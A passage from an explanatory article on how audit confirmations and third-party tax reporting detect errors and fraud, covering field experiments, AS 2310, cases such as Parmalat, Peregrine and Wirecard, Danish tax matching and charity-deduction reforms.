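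Customers were also more likely to report larger errors. When the clothing store overstated a debt by 5%, 38% of customers reported the error on a positive form, compared with 59% when it overstated the debt by 20%. For understated debts the rates were 39% and 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hubbard and Bullington found that the fuel distributor's customers were less likely to spot an error if they had just received an ordinary statement. They suggested that people who had already agreed with one figure paid less attention to the next.

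### What auditors believe, and what confirmations prove

In Armitage's survey for *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, practising auditors put detection rates 20 to 40 percentage points above those measured in these experiments. They did know, however, that negative requests provide weaker evidence than positive ones.

Overconfidence of this size can distort an audit. Suppose an auditor sends 100 positive requests and five customers report genuine errors. If the auditor believes that customers report 75% of errors, they will estimate that the 100 accounts contain about seven. At the 46% rate Yeary measured, the accounts would contain about 11. The auditor might decide that seven small errors are tolerable and do no further testing.

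In a 2008 review, Caster and colleagues concluded that confirmations can be good evidence that a debt exists, but that the research shows limits for many of the other claims in a company's accounts. Customers in the experiments with planted errors had a harder task than confirming that a debt existed. Everyone who received a wrong balance from the clothing store was a real customer who owed most of the amount shown. Customers noticed 20% errors more often than 5% ones, so someone who owes nothing would presumably be much more likely to object if asked to confirm a debt of $50,000, but none of the five experiments tested that case.

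If the company has invented the customer as well as the debt, a properly sent confirmation letter will come back undelivered or go unanswered. Whether the auditor catches the fake debt then depends on how carefully they check it by other means. An auditor who accepts the company's own copy of a purchase order as evidence may approve the debt.

### Do the old results still apply?

The experiments mostly involved individuals with small debts, who received paper letters. Business customers may have accounts departments that match every invoice, but they don't always reply, and in 1972 Hubbard and Bullington found that they answered less often than households. Response rates have since fallen, according to some evidence in the PCAOB's summary of the research. Many banks and other companies now tell customers not to answer unexpected messages about their accounts because these are often attempts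 at fraud, so customers may ignore an auditor's genuine request that looks like one.

Bank confirmations have changed the most. In *An Exploration of Bank Confirmation Process Automation*, Caster, Elder and Janvrin studied records from the largest American confirmation service. Fewer than 2% of electronic requests contained errors that required the auditor to confirm again. Auditors were almost five times as likely as bank employees to make these errors, most often by entering an invalid account number. An earlier version of the study, *Automating the Bank Confirmation Process*, covered the years 2006 to 2015.

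That 2% measures how often a request went wrong in processing, so it can't be compared with the 54% of errors that the clothing store's customers failed to correct on a positive form. A bank employee who looks up an account in the bank's own system should be far more reliable than a customer trying to remember a clothing bill, so the older experiments probably understate how well an honest bank would expose an invented deposit. Their results are a better guide to confirming debts owed by households and small businesses.

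The PCAOB's 2023 literature review found little research on confirmation, and its summary mentions no experiment with planted errors in electronic requests. Such an experiment would be awkward to arrange because a business has to agree to send its customers false balances. Sauls could not send second requests to the borrowers with overstated loans because customers had reacted so badly to the first.

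### What changed under AS 2310

The American auditing profession first required auditors to confirm customers' debts in 1939. The standard that AS 2310 replaced dated from the early 1990s, before email became common in auditing. It kept that requirement, with some exceptions, but had no equivalent rule for cash. Some large accounting firms required their staff to confirm cash anyway, while others only suggested it. AS 2310 now covers both cash and customers' debts.

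For either item, the auditor can look directly at the third party's records instead of asking for a reply, for example by viewing a balance in the bank's own online system. The PCAOB does not classify this as a confirmation, but accepts that it can be at least as persuasive. It also avoids the problem Yeary measured, because the auditor compares the figures instead of relying on a busy customer to do so.

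The rule for customers' debts is more flexible than the rule for cash. If the auditor cannot see the customers' records and experience suggests that the customers won't reply, the auditor may rely instead on evidence such as later payments and shipping documents. This evidence may originate outside the company, but the auditor often gets it from the company's files, where someone could have altered it. The auditor must record the reasons for relying on it and, if the debts carry a significant risk of error or fraud, must also tell the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the audit.

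AS 2310 is also stricter about negative requests. The old standard allowed them when the risk of error was low, the balances were small and numerous, and the recipients were likely to pay attention. Peer reviewers often found auditors using them in the wrong circumstances, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and some large firms' manuals still allowed them as the only direct test of a balance. The PCAOB now requires auditors who use them to gather other evidence as well. Yeary had reached a similar view in 1975, after 80% of the clothing store's customers failed to report an error on a negative form.

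Auditors already had to control the confirmation requests, but PCAOB inspectors kept finding audits in which the company's own staff had sent them or received the replies. Under the new wording, even the company's internal auditors cannot do any of these steps. The PCAOB expected the new standard as a whole to have relatively modest costs and benefits, especially at firms that already followed some of its requirements, but it had too little data to quantify most of the effects.

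## Why have confirmations missed some large frauds?

Most large frauds that got past confirmations did so because the auditor's question never reached an honest person who knew the answer. Someone forged the reply, supplied a false address, or acted as a go-between for the auditor and the bank. A genuine reply can also mislead, because the money may have been in the account for only a day or the person replying may be lying. Auditors can prevent most of these failures by changing how they ask, but they can't prevent a respondent from lying.

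### A forged letter: Parmalat

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company with 36,000 employees, claimed that its subsidiary Bonlat held €3.95 billion (about $4.9 billion) in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. The account did not exist. Bonlat's auditors approved its accounts on the basis of a forged confirmation, according to the SEC's *Complaint* of December 2003. The forged document bore the date 6 March 2003. Bank of America told the auditor, Grant Thornton, that Bonlat had no account there on 17 December, more than nine months later, as CFO.com reported in *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*

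The wider fraud had run since at least 1997, according to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint* of July 2004. Parmalat's former finance chief admitted that all of Bonlat's assets were invented. The company also hid its debts, partly by pretending it had used spare cash to buy back €2.9 billion of its own bonds. In September 2003 it reported debts of €6.4 billion when it owed at least €14.3 billion.

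Parmalat's collapse began in November 2003, when its auditor refused to approve its half-year accounts, partly because the company could not show that it had €500 million in a Cayman Islands hedge fund. Parmalat promised to withdraw the money, failed to do so, and then missed a €150 million bond payment. On 9 December the chairman's son told a New York investment firm that the cash in the accounts did not exist. The press then reported on the supposed Bank of America account, which was much larger, and within days the bank denied that the account existed.

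Auditors can guard against forgery by authenticating the reply, which means confirming that it came from the bank. They can telephone the bank on a number they found independently, use an electronic service that has checked who answers for the bank, or look at the balance in the bank's own system. Any of these would probably have exposed Bonlat's account immediately, since Bank of America had no reason to lie about it.

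### A false address: Peregrine

Russell Wasendorf owned and ran Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker with more than 24,000 customers. He stole over $215 million of their money. He wrote in a signed confession, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*, that the forgeries had begun nearly 20 years earlier.

Peregrine had to keep its customers' money in a separate account, which it held at U.S. Bank in Cedar Falls, Iowa. Wasendorf eventually claimed that this account held more than $200 million. Its average balance from 2005 was about $15.7 million, according to the *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013) that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures markets, filed against the bank.

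The CFTC (2013) found that Peregrine's auditor had let the company's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and name the recipient, and barred her from practising before it. She posted the request herself, but to Wasendorf's post office box. Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012) reports that he had opened the box in 2006 and used it to intercept the bank's mail. He forged a bank employee's signature and sent the request back.

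The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, mailed its confirmation requests to the same address in 2010 and 2011. Its president, Daniel Roth (2012), told the Senate's agriculture committee that the NFA had taken the box number from a letter that appeared to come from the bank.

The NFA did receive a true answer once. In May 2011, according to the CFTC, a bank employee completed the NFA's form and reported a balance of $7.1 million. She also told Wasendorf about the request and gave him a copy. He changed the balance to $218,650,550 and sent the altered form to the NFA. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it arrived by fax a few days after the real one. The NFA had two replies, apparently from the same bank, that differed by more than $210 million, but the fraud continued for another 14 months.

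The fraud ended when the NFA moved from paper to electronic confirmations. Wasendorf refused for months to authorise them and gave in on Sunday 8 July 2012, according to Brian Fox (2012), the founder of Confirmation.com. Within 24 hours the NFA began to receive replies showing that the account had held about $6 million at the end of 2011, compared with the $220 million on Peregrine's bank statement. Wasendorf attempted suicide on 9 July and left his confession. A court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

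Fox was selling the service he credited with the discovery, but farmdoc daily (2016), a University of Illinois publication, also attributes the end of the scheme to the switch. The technology was not essential, though. On 9 July the NFA had Peregrine's staff go to the bank and put the bank's manager on a conference call, who gave the balance as about $5 million.

Under AS 2310, the auditor must send the confirmation request and receive the reply directly, but this gives little protection if the company supplies the address. The auditor needs to find the address in a source the company does not control, and to call the bank if two replies conflict.

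### An intermediary in place of the bank: Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported that trustees held €1.9 billion for it in Asian bank accounts, about a quarter of its balance sheet. In June 2020 it admitted that the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency a few days later. Munich prosecutors later charged its former chief executive, Markus Braun, over accounts going back to 2015. He denied the charges.

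The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not check with the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's cash. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. A trustee's letter shows only what the trustee claims the bank holds, and the trustee works for the client. The letter can still look like third-party evidence because the trustee is outside the company.

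The Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounts for years. In October 2019 the company's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the balances. By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When EY asked the banks to confirm the balances for the 2019 audit, both replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer.

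Auditors can avoid this failure by asking the institution that holds the asset. An electronic confirmation service is also an intermediary, but it only passes on the bank's answer, whereas Wirecard's trustee supplied its own. If a trust arrangement prevents the bank from answering, the auditor has no confirmation of the cash, even if the trustee has signed letters vouching for it.

### A balance that was true for one day: Tether

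Tether, which issues a digital token, told customers in 2017 that it held one US dollar in reserve for every token. The New York Attorney General investigated and published her findings in February 2021 as part of a settlement with Tether and Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange with the same managers. The companies paid $18.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

In mid-2017 Tether struggled to find a bank that would take its business. By September it had about 442 million tokens in circulation but only about $61 million on deposit, in an account its lawyer held for it. On the morning of 15 September, Tether opened a new account and Bitfinex transferred about $382 million into it. An accounting firm checked Tether's balances later that day and saw enough money to cover the tokens, although according to the Attorney General, Tether had lacked that money since at least the start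 of June.

Something similar happened a year later. On 1 November 2018 Tether published a letter from a bank in the Bahamas as evidence that its reserves were complete. The next day it began moving money out of its account there, and it eventually transferred hundreds of millions of dollars to Bitfinex.

The bank's figures were correct on both dates, so authenticating its confirmation and receiving it directly would not have helped. The remedy is to choose the date without warning, so that the claimant cannot arrange the money in advance. An auditor can also ask for every transaction in the weeks before and after that date, which would have revealed the transfers from and to Bitfinex.

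Auditors find it hard to surprise a client in an ordinary audit, because everyone knows when the financial year ends. Banks also usually need the client's permission to answer an auditor, and asking for it warns the client. An auditor can reduce this problem by getting permission at the start of the year for checks on any date.

### Suspected lies from inside the bank: Longtop

In May 2011, Longtop's chief executive told its finance chief, Derek Palaschuk, that the company had held only $131 million in cash at 31 March, not the $421 million shown on its balance sheet. He also said that the company "had been a fraud since 2004" and had never really made a profit. These statements come from Palaschuk's notes, which Judge Shira Scheindlin quotes in her 2014 opinion in *In re Longtop Financial Technologies Limited Securities Litigation*. Longtop's auditor, Deloitte, had approved its accounts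 for six years in a row.

RealClearMarkets pointed out that Deloitte had obtained the confirmations directly from the banks. Palaschuk himself had recommended this in March 2011, telling Deloitte that a company committing fraud could invent all its accounting records. In a draft report dated 2 April, Deloitte said it had confirmed between 85% and 93% of the bank balances.

On the follow-up visits that contradicted these replies, bank staff also reported large loans missing from both the replies and Longtop's books, according to the resignation letter published by Going Concern. When Deloitte began a second round of confirmations, Longtop's staff seized the paperwork on the banks' premises. They also threatened to keep Deloitte's employees in the company's offices unless they left their audit files behind.

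John Hempton, a hedge fund manager, concluded that bank employees, at least in the local branches, had taken part in the Longtop fraud. He stood to profit from the collapse of the company's shares, and forged replies could have left similar evidence. If he was right, none of the remedies for the other cases would have been enough, because a complicit bank employee would have given the same false figure even in reply to an authenticated request sent directly to the bank on an unexpected date.

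Better procedures can address every cause of failure except a counterparty that is willing to lie. In that case, the auditor can only look for a second source that the counterparty does not control, such as the bank's headquarters or a customer.

In October 2010 an analyst told Palaschuk that an official at China Construction Bank, Longtop's largest customer, disputed the $33 million in revenue that Longtop had reported from the bank. The official joked that the real figure might be 33 million yuan, about $5 million. Deloitte discussed the rumours with Longtop's management in November and suggested an independent investigation, but management said it was unnecessary.

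Other evidence did not depend on anyone's reply. An anonymous investor noted that Longtop reported gross margins of 69%, while its competitors' ranged from 15% to 50%. Hempton's firm asked why a company with so much cash needed to raise more. Parmalat's investors had asked a similar question in 2001, and the company had assured them that its money was in liquid investments and readily available. Such oddities can have innocent explanations, but they give an auditor reason to distrust a clean set of confirmations.

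### The questions auditors did not ask

Some frauds succeeded because auditors sent no confirmation requests. In one such case, auditors of the drug company McKesson & Robbins used other procedures and failed to detect invented stock and customer debts, according to the PCAOB. The 1939 rule on confirming customers' debts was a response to this case.

Janvrin, Caster and Elder (2010), in *Enforcement release evidence on the audit confirmation process*, looked for more recent examples in the SEC's published documents on its accounting and auditing cases. They found frauds that auditors might have detected if they had confirmed large cash balances, securities or the terms of important transactions.

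Confirming the terms of a sale matters because a side agreement can change them. Suppose a software company sells $1 million of licences to a distributor in December, and a separate letter lets the distributor return them unsold and pay nothing. The distributor can truthfully confirm that its account shows a debt of $1 million, yet the company may have no right to record a sale. An auditor who asks only about the balance will miss the problem. The auditor would do better to ask the distributor about the payment terms, any right of return and any other promises, and to send the request to someone who would know about them.

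Janvrin and colleagues also found cases where management had asked auditors not to confirm specific accounts. Wasendorf gave U.S. Bank a similar instruction. According to the CFTC, the bank's computer system displayed a note that he had authorised no balance confirmations on the customer account.

A request of this kind succeeded at Longtop. In April 2009 a Deloitte employee planned to ask customers to confirm their contracts, and a Longtop officer objected that this would delay the annual report. The employee called confirmation "a required procedure". Palaschuk demanded to see the rule, and the employee sent him standards that recommended confirming revenue but did not require it. Deloitte then agreed to test the contracts in other ways.

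Longtop's investors argued in court that confirming the contracts would have exposed the fraud. Judge Scheindlin dismissed their claim against Deloitte in 2013. The China Construction Bank official's comments suggest that an honest reply would have contradicted Longtop's books, but the company might have steered the request to someone more cooperative.

Managers can have good reasons for asking an auditor not to confirm an item, such as a dispute with the customer. International auditing standards require auditors to ask for the reason, judge whether it is reasonable, and look for other evidence. If a company objects to confirming an unusually large or profitable item, the auditor should want better evidence for that item than for the rest.

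### Why known frauds cannot give a failure rate

Janvrin and colleagues found several examples in the enforcement cases of collusion with suppliers, customers or related parties, and of auditors failing to authenticate replies. Caster and colleagues had also reported a number of false and forged confirmations in these documents in their 2008 review. So the causes of the famous failures also occur in less famous ones, but counting enforcement cases would not show how often each cause makes a confirmation fail.

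The known cases exclude frauds that are still running and most of those that a confirmation stopped early, if the company quietly corrected its accounts or gave up the attempt.

Suppose that 100 companies each invent a bank balance. In one scenario, confirmations stop 80 of them in the first year without publicity, and ten of the remaining 20 later collapse in public. In another, confirmations stop only ten, and ten of the remaining 90 later collapse in public. The detection rate is 80% in the first scenario and 10% in the second, but someone who studied only the public collapses would find ten frauds that got past a confirmation in either case.

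Enforcement records probably also understate collusion by bank employees, the cause that auditors can do least about. Forgery is fairly easy to prove once an auditor reaches the real bank, because the bank can disown the letter. When a bank employee lies, the letter and signature are genuine, and the employee has a strong reason to keep quiet. Regulators choose which cases to bring, and may prefer those they can prove.

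## What happens when third parties report to the tax authority?

Customers often ignore an auditor's letter, and the auditor cannot write to a lender the company has left out of its books. Tax authorities avoid both problems by requiring counterparties to report every year without being asked. Employers, banks and pension funds tell the authority how much they paid each person, and a computer compares that figure with the person's tax return. Studies show that people rarely contradict a figure the authority already has, although some cheat on other figures instead.

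### How matching works

In the United States, an employer sends the government a form stating each employee's wages and gives the employee a copy. If an employee who earned $60,000 declares only $50,000, the tax authority's computer finds the $10,000 discrepancy, and the authority can ask for an explanation or start an audit.

The computer checks every wage an employer reports, not just a sample. The employee does not choose who makes the report, deliver it or give permission for it. The employee gets a copy and so knows the report exists, which means matching can deter false claims as well as detect them.

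Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, also uses third-party reports to fill in people's tax returns. It receives most of the reports by the end of January and sends out the prefilled returns in mid-March. People have until 1 May to make changes. If they do nothing, the prefilled return becomes final. Someone who wants to understate their salary therefore has to replace the correct figure with a false one, knowing that SKAT supplied the correct one.

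Matching can only test amounts that a third party reports. If a household pays a plumber in cash, SKAT has nothing to compare with the plumber's return.

The effect on incentives can still be very large. As with perjury, a taxpayer who weighs only the gain against the expected cost will hide another dollar of tax if

*p* × (1 + *f*) < 1

where *p* is the probability of detection and *f* is the fine as a share of the hidden tax. With a 5% chance of detection and a 50% fine, hiding the dollar costs 7.5 cents on average. Audit rates are in this range (4.2% of individual returns in Denmark), so economists long wondered why most people paid their taxes, and many of them credited conscience or social pressure.

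Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, argue that the audit rate is the wrong measure of the chance that hidden wages will be detected. If matching exposes a hidden wage 95% of the time, hiding a dollar of tax costs about $1.43 on average. A calculating taxpayer would then declare everything that others have reported and hide much of the rest. The taxpayer might not hide all of it, because a very low declaration can arouse suspicion and put the whole hidden amount at risk of detection.

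### The Danish audit experiment

Kleven and colleagues tested this with SKAT, the Danish tax authority, on about 42,800 people, of whom roughly 25,000 were employees, pensioners or unemployed and the rest were self-employed. SKAT chose half of them at random and audited their 2006 returns without warning. Inspectors examined every item, and the audits took up 21% of SKAT's audit resources in 2007. SKAT did not tell people that they were part of a study. It did not audit the other half, even if their returns would normally have led to an audit.

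The inspectors found that people had evaded tax on 1.8% of net income. Third parties had reported about 95% of all net income, and the remaining 5% accounted for 87% of the evasion.

| | Share that third parties reported | Evasion on that share | Evasion on the self-reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All net income | 95% | 0.3% | 37% |
| All income before deductions and losses | 92% | 0.2% | 15.8% |
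| Self-employment income | 11% | 0.9% | 11.6% |

These figures come from the working paper. In the abstract of the journal article, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) describe evasion as "close to zero" on third-party-reported income and "substantial" on self-reported income. DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022), writing about small-business tax compliance, cite the article and another study for the claim that the undeclared share of self-reported income in Denmark and Italy may well exceed 40%. The published estimate therefore seems to be slightly higher than 37%.

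The 37% is a share of net income, so it is easy to misread. If a consultant reports $50,000 in fees and $40,000 in expenses, and an inspector finds another $4,000 in fees, the hidden amount is 40% of reported net income but only 8% of reported fees. Self-reported gains and losses nearly cancelled out across the Danish population, so Kleven and colleagues warn that the 37% may exaggerate the problem. The 15.8% in the second row is a better guide to how much income people hid.

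The 0.3% also measures only how rarely people contradicted a third party's report, and gives little indication of how often the reports themselves were false. The researchers counted evasion under third-party reporting only if someone declared less than the third party had reported and the inspectors then raised the figure. If an employer reported a wage of $50,000 and an inspector found that it had paid another $5,000 in cash, the $5,000 counted as evasion on self-reported income.

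Inspectors also miss some evasion, especially where there are no records to follow. All the Danish rates are therefore lower limits, and the true gap between the two types of income is probably wider than the measured one.

American figures show a similar pattern. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites a 2012 study by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The study estimated evasion at 56% for personal income with little or no third-party reporting and below 5% for income with substantial reporting. These rates are not directly comparable with the Danish ones. In earlier studies, the IRS multiplied the evasion its auditors found by 3.28 to allow for what they had missed, while the Danish researchers made no such adjustment.

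### Does reporting explain the gap?

SKAT assigned the audits at random, but it did not randomly choose which types of income third parties would report. Wages also differ from a shopkeeper's takings because employers usually pay them in regular amounts and deduct the tax beforehand. These differences could explain some of the gap between 0.3% and 37%.

Self-employed people provide a useful comparison because third parties report part of their income. For example, a company may report the fee it pays a contractor to SKAT. Self-employed Danes evaded tax on 0.9% of the income that others had reported and 11.6% of the income they reported themselves. The second rate is about 13 times the first, compared with more than 100 times for all net income. The comparison is imperfect because a company's payment to a contractor probably leaves more of a trail than cash from a household, whether or not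 the company reports it.

Withholding tax at source explains little of the gap in evasion between third-party-reported and self-reported income. Among types of income that third parties reported, evasion was 0.2% with withholding and 2.1% without it. Withholding may help, but even 2.1% is far below the rates for self-reported income.

Kleven and colleagues also found that sex, age, marital status, church membership, home ownership, type of employer and whether someone lived in Copenhagen together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in whose returns the inspectors corrected. The presence and size of self-reported income and the warning flags from SKAT's computer together accounted for 17%.

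The second stage of the experiment covered only employees. In 2008, after sending out the prefilled returns, SKAT wrote to a third of these employees to say it would certainly audit them. It told another third that it would audit half of their group, and sent the rest no letter. The letters made people more likely to raise the income on their returns, and the threat of a certain audit had the larger effect. But according to the published abstract, neither the letters nor the previous year's audits changed how much third-party-reported income people declared.

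Third-party reporting probably explains most of the gap, although the experiment cannot give an exact share. Greater honesty among wage earners is a hard explanation to support, because the same employees declared more self-reported income when an audit became more likely, but had almost nothing to correct in the figures that SKAT already held.

### Why employers and employees rarely agree on a false wage

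An employer and an employee can defeat matching if they agree on the same false figure. A company might pay a worker $50,000, report $40,000, and split the tax savings with the worker. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez developed a model to explain why this doesn't happen everywhere. In their model, if everyone at a company could make a binding promise never to tell the authorities, the company would report no wages and nobody would pay any tax.

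Real employees can't make such a promise. A large company also needs accurate payroll lists and accounts to run its business, and an employee might reveal them after a quarrel, out of conscience, or by accidentally handing an inspector the wrong file.

Suppose that *N* employees know about the false wages, and that each has an independent probability *e* of revealing them. The chance that everyone keeps the secret is (1 − *e*)^*N*. If someone reveals it, the company and its staff have to pay the hidden tax plus a fine of *f* times that amount. Hiding another dollar of tax pays only if

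[1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*] × (1 + *f*) < 1

The table gives an example in which each employee has a 1% chance of revealing the secret and the fine is 50%.

| Employees who know | Chance that someone reveals it | Average cost of hiding $1 of tax |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | $0.07 |
| 10 | 9.6% | $0.14 |
| 50 | 39.5% | $0.59 |
| 110 | 66.9% | $1.00 |
| 200 | 86.6% | $1.30 |

The company and its staff gain on average by cheating if fewer than 110 people know about it, and lose if 110 or more do. The model assumes that the government discovers cheating only if an employee reveals it, so a large company has a reason to report honestly even if the authority carries out no audits.

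The result depends on how many people know about the misreporting, which may be far fewer than the company employs. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez also considered a company whose employees know only whether it has misreported their own pay. Such a company does best to hide the wages of a few of its highest-paid employees, since this saves the most tax per person. The number of employees whose wages it can safely hide does not grow with the company, so in a very large company the hidden wages are a tiny share of the total.

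But a few people can hide a large amount if the scheme does not involve ordinary wages. The paper's example is illegal tax shelters, which only a handful of accountants may understand. In the example above, a secret that five people share has a 4.9% chance of coming out whether the company employs 50 people or 50,000. Similarly, a false bank confirmation may require only one or two branch employees to stay silent, which could explain how a fraud like Longtop's lasted for years.

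The assumption that employees act independently is strong. A family business may have 20 employees who would all protect the owner, and staff who fear the same manager may all stay quiet. In these cases, each extra person adds less risk than the formula implies.

The available data fit the model but cannot prove it. In random audits of Danish companies, inspectors found less evasion at those with more employees. Countries where more people work for companies with at least ten employees also tend to collect more tax relative to the size of their economies. A study of Mexican payroll taxes, which Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite, found that third-party reporting worked better at larger companies. But large companies differ from small ones in many other ways, such as being more likely to employ professional accountants and to need accounts that satisfy a bank.

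Governments can make secrets harder to keep by rewarding people who reveal them. The IRS pays them 15–30% of the tax it recovers in cases where the evasion exceeds $2 million. In Japan, people who lose their jobs can claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid their social security contributions, and these claims help the authorities find such employers. Dismissed employees also have less to lose by speaking up than current employees do.

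Collusion is harder still if the two sides want to report different figures. Under a value-added tax, a business that buys supplies can usually deduct the tax it paid on them, so it wants the full price recorded, whereas the seller would owe less tax if the recorded price were lower. In Chile, Pomeranz sent audit threats to randomly chosen companies. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez report that the threats had much less effect on transactions that both buyer and seller had to report, which suggests that companies were already declaring these more honestly. A household usually can't deduct the tax, so it has less reason to insist on a receipt.

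### Cheating on figures that nobody else reports

Even when third parties report honestly and completely, their reports may cover only part of a tax calculation. A company's taxable profit is its revenue minus its costs. If customers report what they paid, the authority can check the revenue, but it may have no independent record of the costs.

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority told companies that their declared revenue did not match third-party information. The companies then declared more revenue but also higher costs, which largely offset the increase.

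Suppose a company reports revenue of $1 million and costs of $900,000, leaving a taxable profit of $100,000. The tax authority tells the company that its customers reported paying it $1.2 million. The company raises its reported revenue to match, but also adds $190,000 to its reported costs, so its taxable profit rises by only $10,000.

Some of the extra costs may be real. A company that hid a sale may also have hidden the purchase of the goods it sold, since declaring the purchase could have made the inspectors wonder where the goods had gone. An increase in declared costs therefore doesn't prove that the company lied again. But the authority still can't tell whether the new profit figure is correct, and an auditor who has confirmed only a company's revenue has the same problem.

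One remedy is to get reports from suppliers as well as customers. Another is to tax the figure that the authority can check. In Pakistan, Best and colleagues found that taxes on turnover (total sales) were a useful backstop to taxes on profit, because the authority can observe sales more easily. But a turnover tax distorts production, and because it doesn't depend on costs, a company can owe tax in a year when it made a loss.

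Individuals may also turn to figures that are harder to check. An employee whose salary is already on record can still reduce their tax bill by claiming a deduction that nobody else has reported. Before 1983, French taxpayers could do this by claiming gifts to charity.

### Invented gifts in France

France lets people reduce their tax by giving to charity. Until 1982, donors wrote the amount on their return and kept the charity's receipt in case of an audit. From 1983, they had to attach the receipt.

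*The Effect of Tax Enforcement on Tax Elasticities* (Fack and Landais, 2015) reports that claimed gifts fell by more than 75% in the year after the change. About 20% of taxpayers claimed a gift in samples of tax returns from the 1970s, compared with 9% in samples from 1984 and 1988. By 2000, claimed gifts as a share of income had barely recovered to half their 1982 level.

A fall in claims does not by itself prove that people had been cheating. They might have given less to charity in 1983, or kept giving but not bothered with the receipts.

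Fack and Landais checked the first possibility, a sudden collapse in French giving, against the accounts of the Fondation de France, which collects money for many smaller charities. Its receipts did not fall in 1983. In 1979 it received only 7% of the gifts to foundations that taxpayers reported, but a collapse in giving would probably have reduced its receipts too.

They tested the second possibility by looking at the size of the claims. Someone who gave €10 has less reason to look for a receipt than someone who gave €1,000, so extra paperwork should mainly discourage small claims. But among people who still claimed, small claims became more common after the reform and large ones less common. One would expect this if the old rules had allowed people to invent or exaggerate large gifts.

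Surveys between 2000 and 2004 found that French donors claimed tax relief on about 80% of the money they gave. Fack and Landais compared average claims in 1980–82 with those in 1983–85, and used the survey figure to estimate how much of the fall was due to paperwork. They concluded that about 60% of the money claimed before the reform had never gone to charity.

For every €100 that people claimed under the old rules, this estimate implies roughly €40 of real gifts and €60 of false claims. After the reform, donors claimed about €32 of the €40. The €68 that disappeared from tax returns was therefore about €60 of false claims and €8 of real gifts that donors no longer claimed.

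The 80% comes from surveys conducted about two decades after the reform, and donors may have lost more receipts when the rule was new. If they had claimed only half of their real gifts in the first few years, false claims would have made up about 36% of the total. Fack and Landais reached a similar lower limit of 37.5% by assuming that all the growth in claims between 1984 and 2000 came from donors getting better at claiming.

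The way people responded to tax rates also points to cheating. Saving tax is the only reason to invent a gift, while real donors have other reasons to give, so false claims should respond more strongly to tax rates. A deduction of €100 saves €60 for someone who pays a 60% rate on their last euro of income, but only €20 for someone who pays 20%. Before the reform, claims rose steeply with this saving, but the relationship was much weaker afterwards.

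The size of the tax saving seems to have affected false claims most among people with low incomes and people whose only income was wages. Fack and Landais point out that these groups had few other ways to adjust their taxable income. As in Ecuador, people appear to have cheated on the figures that the authority was least able to check.

### Unclaimed gifts in Denmark

Denmark, by contrast, reduced donors' work in 2008, when charities began to report gifts directly to SKAT, the tax authority, and donors no longer had to. The number of claims doubled, and the new reports revealed little earlier cheating. The title of the working paper on the reform, *Evidence on Unclaimed Charitable Contributions from the Introduction of Third-Party Information Reporting*, refers to the real gifts that people had not been claiming.

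In both countries the charity supplied the evidence, but French donors had to send it in themselves, while Danish donors didn't have to do anything. The French rule therefore removed some real gifts from the figures along with invented ones. Direct reporting in Denmark could also remove invented gifts, but it added real gifts that donors had never bothered to claim.

The headline figures also differ in what they measure, since France's 75% fall is in money and Denmark's doubling is in the number of claims. If the new Danish claims were mostly for small gifts, the total amount may have risen by much less than half. In France, a few large false claims could add up to a lot of money without changing the number of claims much.

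The contrast makes it risky to judge a check by whether claims rise or fall. Suppose charities receive $1 million in gifts and donors claim exactly $1 million. Donors may still have invented $300,000 of the claims and left $300,000 of real gifts unclaimed. The tax authority can detect these errors only by matching individual gifts. A claim with no matching report from a charity may be false, while a report with no matching claim probably reflects a gift that the donor forgot or did not think worth claiming. Donors' disclosures outside the tax system allow a similar comparison.

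Studies in the United States have found signs that some donors claim too little and others too much. Rehavi and Shack, whom Fack and Landais cite, found that some people did not claim all their gifts. Ackerman and Auten, who studied gifts of goods rather than money, found that deductions for donated cars fell significantly when the government tightened the rules for valuing them, which suggests that donors had been overvaluing their cars.

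If a donor gives a charity a car worth $500 and claims $3,000, the charity can still truthfully confirm that it received the car. Its receipt shows that the gift was made, but not what the car was worth, just as a customer's confirmation of a debt doesn't show that the customer will pay it. The tax authority needs other evidence of the value, such as the price the charity got when it sold the car.

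A receipt is also weaker evidence if the donor controls the charity. Yermack studied American chief executives who gave shares to their own private foundations, and found patterns in the timing of the gifts that suggested tax avoidance. The value of such a gift depends on the share price on the day the executive makes it. A foundation that the executive runs can issue an accurate receipt, but it has little reason to question why the executive chose that day.

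## Can donors' records expose false claims about funding?

Donors' records can expose many errors in what an organisation reports about its funding, if the donors must also report. They are much less useful against a funder who wants to stay hidden, who can pay through someone else. Where donors have no duty to report, anyone who doubts an organisation's account has to ask the organisation or the suspected donor, or try to get the records through a court.

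### Political donations in Australia

Australian political parties file a yearly return with the Australian Electoral Commission. Anyone who gives a party more than a set amount (A$14,000 for 2019–20) has to file one as well. The commission compares the two and asks about any differences.

In May 2013 an official told a Senate committee that he thought the latest comparison, for 2011–12, had produced 24 discrepancies. The Australian Electoral Commission's later written reply, *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2013), gave a much fuller count. The commission had 8,571 transactions to match, including donations made, donations received and other receipts.

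| Discrepancy | Number | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Party reported a donation, donor did not | 3 donations | Donors declared two; the commission was pursuing the third |
| Donor reported a donation, party did not | 12 donors | Eleven parties corrected their returns or explained why the donor was wrong |
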